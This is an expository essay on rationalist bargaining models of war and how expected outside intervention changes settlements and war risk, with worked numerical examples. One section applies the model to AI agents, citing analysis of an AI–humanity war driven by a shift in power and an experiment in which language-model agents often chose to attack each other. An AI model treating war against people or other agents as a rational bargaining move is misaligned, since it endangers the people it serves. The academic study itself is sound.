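# How the Expectation of Outside Intervention Changes Bargaining Between Two Disputants

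## Two disputants, an outside power and the settlements both prefer to war

Two parties in a dispute bargain knowing that either may break off talks and fight. What each will accept depends on what it expects from a fight, and that expectation changes if someone else may join in. A Chinese government confident that it could defeat Taiwan alone has to calculate differently if the United States may come to Taiwan's defence. Similar reasoning applies to disputes involving rebels with a foreign patron or a company that thinks a court may take its side. Political scientists study the subject mainly as extended deterrence, which means threatening to fight to prevent an attack on someone else. The expectation of intervention may prevent a war, change only the terms of peace and not the risk of war, or embolden the protected side to bring on the fight its protector wanted to avoid.

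Telling these effects apart first requires a model of the dispute with no third party. Most formal work starts from the model in Fearon (1995), *Rationalist Explanations for War*, which was built to explain why wars happen even though they are destructive. Whatever division a war ends in, both sides would have done better to agree on it beforehand and avoid the losses from fighting. They know this before they start, so a good explanation of war has to identify what stops them from agreeing.

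### War as a costly lottery

A challenger and a target dispute a prize worth 1, such as a territory. The challenger wants to change the existing division and may use force to do so. A settlement gives the challenger a share x and leaves 1 − x for the target.

Suppose war is a lottery over a prize worth 1. The challenger wins the whole prize with probability p, the target wins it with probability 1 − p, and each side pays its own cost whether it wins or loses. The challenger's expected payoff from war is p minus its cost, so it prefers any larger share to fighting. The target's expected payoff is 1 − p minus its cost, so it will tolerate any challenger's share up to p plus the target's cost. Both sides prefer every share between those two limits to war, and Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so a range exists whenever fighting costs either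 side anything.

His example is a quarrel over $100 in which each side can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each at least $31. A less even contest is more useful for studying intervention. Suppose the challenger wins with probability 0.7 without outside help, each side's cost of war is 0.1, and the status quo is an equal division.

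| Outcome | Challenger | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| War, after costs | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Settlement at the bottom of the range | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Settlement at the top of the range | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Both sides prefer a settlement to war if it gives the challenger between 0.6 and 0.8. The challenger would rather fight than keep the status quo, which gives it only 0.5, so its threat is credible. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls such a state dissatisfied. If the status quo gave it 0.65, fighting would make it worse off, and a target that knew this could ignore the threat.

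A fully informed target concedes when the threat is credible, and the size of the concession depends on who makes the offer. In Powell's version the target proposes, and it concedes 0.6, just enough that the challenger gains nothing by fighting. In Fearon's version the challenger takes a larger share and the target can only accept or fight, so the challenger takes 0.8. In both versions the target does at least as well by conceding as by going to war, which would leave it with 0.2 on average.

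Fearon defines the cost figures relative to the value of the stakes, so a state that cares little about a territory has a high cost of fighting for it even if its army would suffer few losses.

### Why rational disputants still fight

Of Fearon's three explanations, the one later modellers have used most is private information combined with a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose the challenger does not know the target's cost of fighting and considers every value from 0 to 0.2 equally likely. A demand of 0.7 is safe, because even a target with no costs expects only 0.3 from war. A larger demand brings the challenger a better settlement if the target yields, but leads to war if it does not. By Fearon's formula for this trade-off, the best demand is 0.75. There is a 25% chance that the target's cost is below 0.05, in which case it will fight rather than accept. The challenger takes that risk to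 raise its average return from 0.7 to 0.7125.

The challenger learns nothing if the target announces that its costs are low, because a target with high costs would gain from making the same announcement. Fearon proves that costless announcements leave both the demand and the risk of war unchanged, setting aside equilibria in which the challenger picks its demand at random. A signal must be costly to be informative, and his examples include mobilising troops, signing alliance treaties and staking a leader's reputation at home. Costly signals can also make war more likely, since running a real risk of war is one of the more convincing ways to show readiness to fight.

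Disagreement about who would win can also rule out a settlement. In the example, if the challenger puts its chance of victory at 0.7 and the target puts the challenger's chance at 0.5 or less, there is no settlement that both prefer to war, because the gap between their estimates is at least as large as their combined costs of 0.2. Fully rational parties with the same information would not disagree in this way, so the gap must come from something only one of them knows. Fearon includes the intentions of third states among the possibilities.

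Fearon's main historical case is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty, and Japan could not correct the Russian view without revealing how it planned to win. Fearon acknowledges that such cases may be unusual. He knew of no clear case in which leaders inferred from an opponent's stubbornness in a crisis that it was militarily stronger than they had thought, though they very often revise their view of its willingness to fight.

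In a commitment problem, by contrast, both sides can see a good settlement, but one of them would later break it. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without an effective sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. If the challenger wins with probability 0.8 when it strikes first and 0.6 when the target does, the challenger will hold back only if it gets more than 0.7, and the target only if the challenger gets less than 0.7, so no settlement keeps both from striking.

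A shift in power over time has the same effect. A challenger that is growing stronger can promise to stay moderate, but it will demand more once it is strong, and a target that foresees this may attack while its chances are still good. In Fearon's account, the declining side fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. Powell shows that the same condition underlies these cases and disputes over territory that itself confers military strength. In each, power is about to shift within a single period by more than the two sides together save by keeping the peace.

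The remaining explanation is a prize that the parties cannot divide, such as a throne. Fearon accepted this as a logical possibility but thought it rarely decisive, because states can usually compensate each other or link one issue to another. Powell rejects it as a separate explanation. The two sides could draw lots for the whole prize, with the challenger winning seven times in ten. Each would have the same chance of winning as in war but avoid the losses from fighting, so their expected payoffs would be 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 0.6 and 0.2. But whoever loses the draw can refuse to hand over the prize and fight anyway, which is a commitment problem. This argument is convincing, and it reduces Fearon's three explanations to two.

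Powell also doubts that lack of information explains as much about war as most models imply. In the late 1930s the British government was deeply unsure what Hitler wanted, and it made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. As his aims became clearer, the government became surer that it would rather fight than meet them. If ignorance alone had been the problem, learning more should have made a settlement easier. Lack of information also has trouble explaining long civil wars, since after a few years of fighting each side has a fair idea of what the other can do.

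### What an outside power changes

An outside power is any third party that may join the fight, such as another state, a court, a government or an AI system. It matters to both of the remaining explanations for war, because its intentions add to the disputants' uncertainty and because it may be able to enforce a settlement.

The outside power's entry can change who wins. If it fights beside the target, the challenger's 0.7 chance of winning no longer applies. Its involvement can also change how much each side suffers. A wider war usually destroys more, though an ally's money and weapons may lighten the target's burden. An outside power can also hurt the challenger through sanctions without sending soldiers.

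The third change is in what each side believes. The disputants bargain on their estimates of the intervention probability, r, the chance that the outside power joins if fighting starts. If they believe in the help, a higher r moves the range of settlements before the outside power acts or any fighting begins. Their estimates may differ. Fearon remarks that states often know better than their opponents what an ally will or will not fight for, so the target may well be better informed. In the Korean War, a common example of errors on both sides, North Korea misjudged American willingness to defend the South, and the United States then misjudged China's willingness to defend the North.

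Extended deterrence is general before a crisis, when the standing prospect of outside help keeps the challenger from making a challenge. It is immediate once the challenger has threatened the target and the outside power is trying to stop an attack. The research company NSI (2024) points out in a paper on crisis behaviour that the start of a crisis means general deterrence has failed. Studying only crises therefore leaves out the cases where general deterrence succeeded. Signorino and Tarar (2006), in *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, modelled immediate deterrence as a formal game with private information. Their attacker, protégé and defender correspond to the challenger, the target and the outside power.

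The most formal way to promise help is a defence pact, a treaty that obliges one state to help another militarily if the other is attacked. Such promises also affect how the target behaves. Emboldenment is a target's greater readiness to resist, make demands or provoke because it expects help. For example, a target that would have conceded 0.6 may now refuse to move from 0.5. A target shows restraint when it makes a concession or acts cautiously because the outside power could withhold help.

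Fearon's guarantee that a mutually preferable settlement exists covers only two players, and an outside power with its own stake in the outcome adds a third. Gallop (2016), in *More dangerous than dyads*, gave a third state its own preferred policy and showed that the guarantee can fail even when everyone is fully informed and every agreement is enforceable. Suppose three equally strong states prefer policies at 0, 0.5 and 1 on a line, and war lowers each one's payoff by 0.1. By Gallop's formulas, the state at 0 would rather fight the middle state one-on-one than accept any policy above 0.35, and the state at 1 would rather do the same than accept any policy below 0.65, so no policy is acceptable to both.

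With these numbers, the prospect of intervention prevents war. If either extreme state attacks the middle one, the other extreme state does better by joining in, and the attacker prefers a policy of 0.5 to a three-way war. With other numbers, two states fight while the third stays out, or all three fight. The bargaining failure depends on the dispute being over a policy that affects everyone. When the parties are dividing a good, Gallop finds that there is always a division that all three prefer to war.

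Gallop also reports that about 15% of militarised disputes with more than two participants become wars, compared with 2% of disputes between two states. This difference is weak evidence of third parties' effect, because the disputes that attract outsiders may have been more dangerous from the start.

### AI agents as disputants

The model requires disputants with partly conflicting goals and a costly way of fighting, and an intervention requires someone able to step in. The disputants need not be states, and AI agents can fit this description. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, observe that agents which faithfully serve different users will have partly conflicting goals because their users do. The paper's definition of conflict includes lawsuits as well as wars. It covers any outcome, among parties whose interests partly overlap, that could have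 been better for one of them without being worse for another.

In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni (2026) describes two agents negotiating over something like computing power or a legal settlement. If their demands are incompatible, conflict is one possible fallback. An agent's strategy in the model may depend on whether third parties are observing.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) explicitly borrows the distinction between information problems and commitment problems from Fearon and Powell's work on war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) applies the bargaining model to a war between AI systems and people, treating the rapid growth of AI capabilities as the shift in power.

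Some direct evidence suggests that the number of parties also affects whether AI agents go to war. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had language models play a repeated game in which each agent chose each round between attacking and doing nothing. War broke out in 65% of two-agent games and 81.3% of three-agent games. However, the third agent was another potential attacker and could not defend another agent.

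## How an expected intervention moves the range of settlements

The simplest way to add an outside power to the bargaining model is to treat the probability of intervention, r, as a fixed number that both disputants know. In reality, outside powers often react to what the challenger demands, and disputants often disagree about r. Leaving out these complications isolates the effect of the expectation itself.

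### The shift

In the running example, the challenger wins with probability 0.7 if the target fights alone. Suppose that outside help would cut this to 0.4. Before any fighting, the challenger's chance of winning is the average of the two figures, weighted by how likely each case is:

p = (1 − r) × 0.7 + r × 0.4 = 0.7 − 0.3r

The bargaining range still runs from p minus the challenger's cost to p plus the target's cost. With both costs at 0.1, it runs from 0.6 − 0.3r to 0.8 − 0.3r.

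| Intervention probability (r) | Challenger's chance of winning | Settlements both prefer to war | Does the challenger gain by fighting over a status quo of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.80 | Yes, by 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.525 to 0.725 | Yes, by 0.025 |
| 1/3 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.70 | Indifferent |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.65 | No |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 to 0.50 | No |

Each increase of ten percentage points in r moves both ends of the range by 0.03 in the target's favour. The width stays at 0.2 because intervention in this version changes only each side's chance of winning, not the costs of fighting.

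If the target makes the offer, as in Powell's version, it gives the challenger 0.525 instead of 0.6 when r is 0.25. When r is above one third, the target concedes nothing, because the challenger would rather keep its 0.5 than fight.

The one-third threshold depends on how much the challenger already holds under the status quo. A challenger that holds 0.55 loses its reason to fight once r exceeds one sixth, while one that holds 0.35 would still fight until r reached five sixths. If the challenger holds only 0.25, it has a reason to fight even when intervention is certain, because war against both opponents would still be worth 0.3.

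The size of the shift depends on r multiplied by how much intervention would reduce the challenger's chance of winning. In this model, a weak ally that is certain to intervene can therefore move the range as far as a strong ally that might not. For example, a 50% chance of help that cuts the challenger's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.4 has the same effect as certain help that cuts it from 0.7 to 0.55.

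Enough outside help might also make the target the side that wants to change the division. When r is 1, the target expects 0.5 from war, the same as it gets from the status quo. If the outside power were any stronger, the target would expect to gain by fighting, but only if the outside power were willing to support it in a war the target had started.

### Costs and the width of the range

Suppose the outside power's entry would lower the challenger's war payoff by a further 0.1, through sanctions or heavier bombing. At r = 0.5, the challenger's expected war payoff falls by 0.05, from 0.45 to 0.40, and the range widens from 0.45–0.65 to 0.40–0.65. The top of the range does not move because the target's prospects in war are unchanged.

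This extra cost also makes deterrence easier. The challenger now expects 0.6 − 0.4r from war, so it prefers 0.5 to fighting once r exceeds one quarter. Even with the odds unchanged, sanctions with an expected cost of 0.1 would cancel the challenger's gain from war.

Help with the target's costs has the opposite effect on the width. If the outside power would send money and weapons that save the target 0.05, the expected saving at r = 0.5 is 0.025. The target can then afford to hold out for more, and the range narrows from 0.45–0.65 to 0.45–0.625. With both effects included, the width is:

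width = 0.2 + r × (extra cost to the challenger − saving to the target)

The width of the range depends only on the two disputants' costs, so the outside power's losses in the war, however large, do not widen it. A large enough subsidy could eliminate the range. If the outside power were certain to reward the target with more than 0.2 for fighting, and the challenger's costs stayed the same, no settlement would satisfy both disputants.

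Short of that extreme, a narrower range does not cause war between fully informed disputants. The range's width affects the risk of war only when the side making the demand does not know where the range ends.

### The neutrality result

The challenger again makes a single demand without knowing the target's cost, and war follows if the target refuses. It now considers every value of that cost from 0 to 0.4 equally likely, instead of 0 to 0.2. Its own cost is still 0.1.

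It helps to write the demand as p + t, where t is the amount by which the challenger asks for more than its chance of winning. Accepting leaves the target with 1 − p − t, while fighting gives it 1 − p minus its cost. The target therefore fights if its cost is below t, which happens with probability t/0.4. The challenger's expected payoff is:

(t/0.4) × (p − 0.1) + (1 − t/0.4) × (p + t) = p + 0.75t − 2.5t²

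The payoff is highest when 0.75 − 5t = 0, so t = 0.15. The chance of winning, p, adds the same amount to the payoff whatever t is, so the best t doesn't depend on p. The challenger always demands 0.15 more than its chance of winning, and the risk of war is always 0.15/0.4, or 37.5%.

When r rises from 0 to 0.5, p falls from 0.70 to 0.55 and the best demand falls from 0.85 to 0.70. The target gets better terms if it settles, but war is just as likely as before. Political scientists call this the neutrality result. Fearon's general solution has the same property for a wide class of beliefs about the target's cost, provided the best demand carries some risk and is less than the whole prize.

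Expected help emboldens the target here. If the challenger kept demanding 0.85 when r was 0.5, the target would fight whenever its cost was below 0.30, and the risk of war would double to 75%. The challenger foresees this and lowers its demand by exactly as much as the target's war payoff has risen. To show that protection causes wars, we therefore need evidence both that protected targets refuse demands they would otherwise have accepted and that challengers failed to lower their demands to match, perhaps because they had a lower estimate of r than the targets did.

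Changes in cost do affect the risk of war. If expected intervention raises the challenger's cost from 0.1 to 0.15, the payoff becomes p + 0.625t − 2.5t², and the best t falls to 0.125. The risk drops to 0.125/0.4, or 31.25%. At r = 0.5, the challenger would now demand 0.675. War is now worse for the challenger, so it demands a little less to make war less likely.

An outside power that pays part of the target's war costs can raise or lower the risk of war, depending on whether it pays a fixed amount or a share. Suppose the target's cost would otherwise lie between 0.05 and 0.45, and the outside power pays a fixed 0.05. The possible costs then run from 0 to 0.4, and the risk of war rises from 31.25% to 37.5%. If the cost would otherwise lie between 0 and 0.4 and the outside power pays half of it, the possible costs run from 0 to 0.2, and the risk falls from 37.5% to 25%. Paying half narrows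 the bargaining range on average, but it also halves the challenger's uncertainty about where the range ends, and in this example the second effect is stronger.

Neutrality also fails when the target is nearly helpless. A challenger that wins with probability 0.95 would like to demand 1.10, but the whole prize is worth only 1, so it demands 1. The target then fights only if its cost is below 0.05, which has a 12.5% chance. If expected outside help cuts the challenger's chance of winning to 0.80, its best demand is 0.95 and the risk of war returns to 37.5%. The help leaves the target much better off but makes war three times as likely, because the target's better chance of winning makes it willing to fight at higher costs.

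### Ethnic minorities with foreign patrons

The same logic applies inside a state. A government decides how to treat a minority, the minority accepts this treatment or rebels, and a foreign patron may come to the minority's aid. Here the government is the side making the demand, and the minority is the target. A patron's promise of aid should make the minority bolder, but if both sides know about the promise, it should also make the government more generous.

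*Ethnic Bargaining in the Shadow of Third-Party Intervention* (Cetinyan 2002) developed this argument in a model where the government, the minority and the outside power all act strategically. The model was meant to explain why weak ethnic groups mobilise and rebel about as often as strong ones. If rebellion depended simply on the chance of success, strong groups and groups with foreign support should rebel more. In the model, a group's strength, including its access to outside intervention, affects how well the state treats it but not how likely it is to rebel.

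Cetinyan's model also implies no correlation between how badly a government treats a minority and how likely outsiders are to intervene, contrary to the expectation that outsiders rescue the worst-treated groups. A government that foresees intervention can improve its treatment of the group in advance.

Cetinyan tested the argument on Minorities at Risk, a data set covering ethnic groups around the world, and found support for it. This is useful evidence that neutrality can hold outside the formal model, but the central prediction is that there is no effect, and a study can fail to detect an effect that exists. Access to a patron is hard to measure, and poor measurement tends to hide real relationships. Patrons also choose whom to support. If they prefer groups that were already likely to rebel, and their support then deters governments from provoking those groups, the two tendencies could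 cancel out in the data.

Thyne (2006), in *Cheap Signals with Costly Consequences*, argues that the effect of outside support depends on how the outside power signals it. Thyne argues that costly signals, which show that the outside power is serious, should not change the likelihood of civil war because the government and the opposition both adjust their positions to them. Cheap signals, such as supportive statements that commit the outside power to little, can make war more likely because one side may respond by demanding too much.

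### When neutrality fails

The neutrality result matters to a government deciding whether to sell weapons to one side of a dispute that has not yet become a war. If neutrality holds and the sale changes only the odds of victory, the government can ignore the risk of causing a war. It therefore needs to know which assumptions produce the result.

Scholars have often attributed it to risk neutrality, the assumption that a disputant values a 60% chance of the whole prize as much as a certain 60% share. A risk-averse disputant prefers the certain share. Suppose each side values a share at its square root, so half the prize is worth about 0.71 and the whole prize is still worth 1. The other assumptions are unchanged, with the challenger's cost at 0.1 and the target's between 0 and 0.4.

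A weak challenger that would win a war with probability 0.2 has a best demand of about 0.37, and the risk of war is about 2%. If the target gains an outside supporter and the challenger's chance of winning falls to 0.1, its best demand falls to about 0.29, but the risk of war rises to about 14%. Here, helping the side that was already getting more from the settlement makes war more likely. Outside support that raised the challenger's chance from 0.1 to 0.2 would make war less likely, even though the challenger would demand more.

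This happens because a small share of the prize matters more to a side that has little. When the target's war payoff rises, the challenger has to concede part of the prize to keep the risk of war unchanged. If the challenger has less than half the prize, that concession hurts it more than the fall in its own war payoff does. Peace becomes less attractive relative to war, so the challenger accepts a greater risk of it.

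A challenger with more than half has reasons both for caution and for a bolder demand. It loses little by conceding, which favours caution. But as its share shrinks, each further slice becomes more valuable to it and less painful for the target to give up, which favours a bolder demand. Either effect can be the larger one. If the target's cost could be anything from 0 to 1, and expected help cut the challenger's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.3, the challenger's best demand would fall from about 0.79 to 0.67, but the risk of war would rise from about 4% to 12%, so helping the side with the smaller share would make war more likely.

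Risk aversion can also remove the danger of war altogether. In the original example, the challenger's chance of winning falls from 0.70 to 0.55, and the target's cost is at most 0.4. A challenger with square-root preferences takes no risk in either case. It can safely demand about 0.91 of the prize when its chance is 0.70 and about 0.80 when its chance is 0.55, because the target would rather accept a small share than gamble on a war.

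Even when both sides are risk-neutral, an expected intervention can change the width of the range of settlements. The standard model treats the costs of war as fixed, but in a contest model each side chooses how much to spend on fighting. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and each unit the challenger spends counts for twice as much as a unit the target spends. After subtracting its own spending, the challenger expects about 0.44 from war and the target about 0.11. They spend the remaining 0.44 on fighting, and this is the width of the range. If outside help makes the sides equally effective, each expects 0.25 and together they spend 0.5, so the range widens.

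An even contest is more wasteful because both sides try harder, so there is more to gain by settling. Suppose war also brings the challenger a separate loss of 0.1 and the target a loss between 0 and 0.7 that only the target knows. In this model, the risk of war is about 11% when the challenger has the two-to-one advantage. Outside help that makes the sides equal lowers the risk to about 7%, but help that gives the target a two-to-one advantage raises it back to 11%.

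A change in the odds of victory can leave the risk of war unchanged even when the disputants are not risk-neutral. Suppose the challenger is risk-averse and the target is risk-seeking in exactly the opposite way, so that any transfer of the prize adds as much to one side's payoff as it takes from the other's. This is the standard model with the prize measured in payoffs instead of shares, so the result still holds. It can also hold for small changes in the odds when both sides have the same curved preferences, if the best demand is an equal split and the curve is straight at that point.

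Neutrality therefore depends on the two sides' preferences and war payoffs together. It requires that a shift in power lower one side's war payoff by as much as it raises the other's, and that the terms of peace can transfer value between them at the same rate. Real interventions will often violate the first requirement because they change how destructive a war would be as well as who would win it, so the result is more useful as a baseline than as a forecast. Someone who believes that expected intervention raises or lowers the risk of war should be able to say which condition fails, and in which direction.

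### Making a challenge and failing to settle it

In the standard model, 37.5% is the risk that bargaining breaks down into war once the challenger has made a demand. The overall chance of war is that risk multiplied by the chance that the challenger makes a demand at all. Expected intervention can make a demand less likely without changing the risk of war once one is made.

Suppose the earlier risk-neutral challenger, with a status quo of 0.5, can back down if the target refuses its demand. While r is below one third, the challenger prefers fighting to backing down, so its threat is credible and the risk of war is 37.5%. Once r is above one third, the target knows that the challenger would rather keep 0.5 than fight, so the target can refuse any demand. If the outside power helps only a target that has been attacked, the risk of war drops from 37.5% to zero at this threshold. Small changes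 in r that don't cross the threshold don't affect the risk.

The threshold is much higher in Fearon's version, where the target would have to start the war. At r = 0.5, the challenger's war payoff is only 0.45, but its best move is still to take 0.70. It keeps that share with probability 62.5% and otherwise ends up in a war, for an average payoff of about 0.61, compared with 0.5 if it leaves the target alone. Challenging remains worthwhile until r reaches about 0.85. For any r between one third and 0.85, whether the outside power deters a challenge therefore depends on which disputant would have to start the fighting.

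This first stage is largely missing from the dispute between a government and a minority. The government has to treat the minority in some way, so it is always making an offer in effect. A finding that expected intervention doesn't change the chance of bargaining breaking down therefore applies more directly to the chance of rebellion, which may be one reason the result looks plausible in Cetinyan's setting. Two states, by contrast, can leave a border alone for decades, so expected intervention has more opportunity to prevent a challenge.

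The distinction also affects what researchers can learn from data. In a hypothetical set of 100 disputes, the challenger's existing share varies evenly from 0 to 1, challengers can back down, and everything else matches the risk-neutral example. With no outside power, 60 challengers have a credible threat, and between 22 and 23 disputes end in war. With r at 0.5, 45 have a credible threat and about 17 disputes end in war. The expected help prevents a quarter of the wars, but a researcher who studied only the crises would find that 37.5% led to war with or without it, and might conclude that outside help made no difference.

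## When the outside power's choice depends on the demand

An outside power that would ignore a small border change may go to war over an annexation. The challenger can then lower the probability of intervention by asking for less.

### Asking for less to keep the outside power out

Most research on extended deterrence examines how an outside power can deter an attacker, but Werner (2000), in *Deterring Intervention*, examined how an attacker can deter the outside power. She argued that the attacker can moderate its demands until the outside power no longer finds them worth fighting over.

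Suppose the running example changes so that the challenger takes only the share it demanded if it wins a war, and the equal division stands if it loses. The outside power cares about the target's share as much as the target does, and joining the war would cost it 0.06. Its entry would cut the challenger's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.4, which saves the target, on average, 0.3 of the amount demanded above 0.50. This saving exceeds 0.06 only if that amount is more than 0.20, so the outside power joins only if the challenger demands more than 0.70.

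A target that expects to fight alone would concede up to 0.83, and one that expects help would concede up to 0.67. The challenger's best demand is therefore 0.70. The outside power stays out at that demand, and the target accepts because it knows it would fight alone. With no outside power, the challenger would have taken 0.83. The outside power reduces the target's concession by 0.13 without making a promise or sending troops, so a record of interventions would not show its effect.

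An outside power that is more willing to intervene helps the target only up to a point. If joining cost the outside power only 0.03, it would fight over any demand above 0.60, but the challenger would still get 0.67 because the target would rather concede that much than fight, even with help.

For demands between 0.67 and 0.83, the target's answer depends on whether it expects help. Yuen (2009) studied the target's side of the problem in *Target Concessions in the Shadow of Intervention*. According to Benson's (2013) summary of her results, expected help makes allied states bargain more aggressively, which may raise the risk of war or may only change the settlement. In the example, only the settlement changes if the disputants agree on when the outside power would join. But if the challenger wrongly thinks that joining would cost the outside power 0.09, it expects the outside power to stay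 out for demands up to 0.80, so it demands 0.80. The target knows that help is coming and refuses. The challenger then fights both states for an expected 0.52, when it could have had 0.70 by demanding less.

### An ally that advises concession

An outside power with a defence pact can also advise the target before the target replies. *To Concede or to Resist?* (Fang, Johnson and Leeds 2014) presents a three-player model in which an alliance affects both the challenger's demand and the target's answer. In the model, a target that values the alliance highly may concede because its ally recommends a settlement. The paper's statistical analysis supports this prediction.

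The logic is easiest to follow in a simple version where everyone is fully informed:

1. The challenger demands a share x of the prize.
2. The ally either promises to fight beside the target or advises it to concede.
3. The target concedes or resists.
4. If the target resists, war follows, and the ally joins or stays out.

All three value the prize at 1, and the ally values the target's share as if it were its own. The target wins with probability 0.3 alone and 0.6 with its ally. War lowers the target's payoff by 0.1. Resisting against the ally's advice would damage the alliance and lower the target's payoff by another 0.1.

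Three thresholds determine the outcome. The first, x(1), is the largest demand the target would concede if its ally had promised to help. Fighting with help is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the target, so x(1) is 0.5. The second, x(2), is the largest demand the ally would rather have the target concede than join a war over. Joining is worth 0.6 minus the ally's own war cost, so x(2) is 0.4 plus that cost. The third, x(3), is the largest demand the target would concede rather than fight alone against its ally's advice. Fighting that way is worth 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1 to the target, so x(3) is 0.9.

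| | No ally | Ally with a war cost of 0.2 | Ally with a war cost of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x(1): target's limit with help | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x(2): ally's limit | – | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| x(3): target's limit alone | 0.8 (no alliance to damage) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Challenger's best demand | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Share the target keeps | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

In the coordination equilibrium, the target follows its ally's advice. It resists a demand above x(1) if the ally promises to fight, and it concedes anything up to x(3) if the ally tells it to. The challenger demands x(2), the most it can ask for without prompting the ally to promise help. If x(2) is above x(3), the challenger demands only x(3), because the target would fight a larger demand even alone.

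The ally with a war cost of 0.2 doubles the share of the prize that the target keeps, from 0.2 to 0.4. It also restrains the target, which would refuse any demand above 0.5 if it were sure of help. The ally would rather lose another 0.1 of the prize than fight a war.

The target gains nothing by ignoring this advice. If it resisted and war began, the same ally would join, because joining would then give it 0.4 and staying out 0.3. But the rescue would be worth 0.5 to the target, minus 0.1 for the damaged alliance, which leaves the same 0.4 it keeps by conceding. A target that did not value the alliance would refuse any demand above 0.5 and draw its ally into the war.

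The ally with a war cost of 0.6 leaves the target worse off than it would be with no ally. This ally would never fight, and the challenger knows it. A target with no ally would resist any demand above 0.8, but this one concedes 0.9 to avoid a quarrel with its ally. The extra 0.1 is the value the target places on the alliance. The ally loses too, since it also wanted the target to keep more. Czechoslovakia was in a similar position in 1938, when its ally France pressed it to give up the Sudetenland to Germany and it complied without fighting.

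Between these two cases, the challenger's demand rises with the ally's war cost. If the ally always fought when it promised to and stayed out when it said it would, the alliance would improve the target's settlement only if the ally's war cost was below 0.4. A target might still keep an ally with a higher war cost for trade, weapons or help in other disputes.

### Uncertainty about the ally

Nobody fights in these examples because everyone knows what everyone else would do. War becomes possible if the challenger does not know the ally's war cost. Suppose the challenger's own war cost is 0.1, and it believes the ally is reluctant with 60% probability and willing with 40% probability. A demand of 0.6 is safe. A demand of 0.9 succeeds if the ally is reluctant but otherwise leads to a war against both opponents, worth 0.3 to the challenger. The larger demand is worth 0.66 on average, which is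 more than 0.6, so the challenger takes the risk. The alliance therefore creates a 40% chance of war in a dispute that would have ended in a concession without it.

This assumes that the challenger cannot withdraw its demand after hearing the ally's answer. If it could, it would demand 0.9 and drop to 0.6 as soon as the ally promised to fight. A public promise made early enough can therefore prevent a war that the same promise would not prevent if made privately to the target.

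The ally fears entrapment, which means being drawn into a war when it would have preferred a settlement. This can happen when the challenger overestimates how much the target values the alliance. Suppose the ally has a war cost of 0.2 and the challenger believes the target would lose 0.05 if the alliance were damaged. The challenger demands 0.55, which a target with that loss would concede even if it expected the ally's help. But the target does not care about the alliance. It expects 0.5 from fighting with help and 0.45 from conceding, so it fights. The ally wanted it to concede, but joins the war because it gets 0.4 by fighting and 0.3 by standing aside.

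The target fears abandonment, which happens when it resists because it expects help that never comes. Suppose the ally has a war cost of 0.6 and the challenger demands 0.9, but the target wrongly believes that its ally would step in. The target resists and fights alone. It gets 0.1 on average, the same as if it had conceded, because the demand left it only what it could expect from fighting alone. The challenger is worse off, since it gets 0.6 from the war instead of 0.9 from a settlement. Challengers therefore also have a reason to want a reluctant ally to make its reluctance clear to the target.

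The neutrality result does not cover these wars, because it assumes that both disputants have the same estimate of the intervention probability.

### An outside power with its own stake in the prize

Unlike the ally in the previous example, which wanted the target to keep the prize, many outside powers want something for themselves, such as oil. A more valuable oilfield is more tempting to attack, but an outside power that buys the oil also has more reason to defend the field. Battiston, Bizzarri and Franceschin (2025), in *Third-party interest, resource value, and the likelihood of conflict*, worked out which effect is stronger.

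In the simplest model, the challenger decides whether to attack the holder of a resource worth v, and the outside power then decides whether to defend the holder. There is no bargaining, so the model covers only whether a challenge happens. The challenger wins with probability p if the outside power stays out and always loses if the outside power joins. If the challenger wins, the outside power loses access to the resource. The challenger and the outside power each have a war cost that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to M, and both learn these costs before the challenger decides.

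The challenger wants to attack if pv, its expected gain, is greater than its own war cost. The outside power would intervene if pv, now its expected loss, is greater than its war cost. An attack therefore happens only when pv lies above the challenger's cost and below the outside power's. The probability of this is:

(pv/M) × (1 − pv/M)

The first factor is the temptation to attack, and the second is the chance that the outside power would find it too expensive to respond. With M at 1 and p at 0.5, the numbers are:

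| Value of the resource (v) | Chance of attack with no outside power | Chance of attack with an outside power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20% | 16% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 25% |
| 1.6 | 80% | 16% |
| 2.0 | 100% | 0% |

As the resource becomes more valuable, the risk of war rises to 25% and then falls. The outside power never intervenes in this model, because the challenger attacks only when it knows that no intervention will follow. Even so, at a value of 1.6, the prospect of intervention prevents four attacks in five.

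In the full model, a richer resource holder can buy a stronger army, so it needs less help, and the outside power can back the challenger instead. Battiston and colleagues prove that the risk of war still rises with the resource's value when that value is low. At high values, the risk falls as the value rises if the outside power's incentive to intervene is strong enough. As the resource becomes more valuable, the outside power's profit from it must grow proportionally faster than the challenger's chance of winning shrinks, and must eventually justify even the most expensive intervention. This condition is easier to meet if the outside power can demand better terms from a resource holder it has rescued. When the condition holds, the outside power sides with the holder of a very valuable resource, because it would get access whichever side it backed and backing the holder avoids a war.

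A rise and fall in the data alone would not show that outside powers are responsible. The same pattern can appear without an outside power if resource wealth makes the holder too strong to attack, as Collier and Hoeffler proposed to explain Saudi Arabia's stability.

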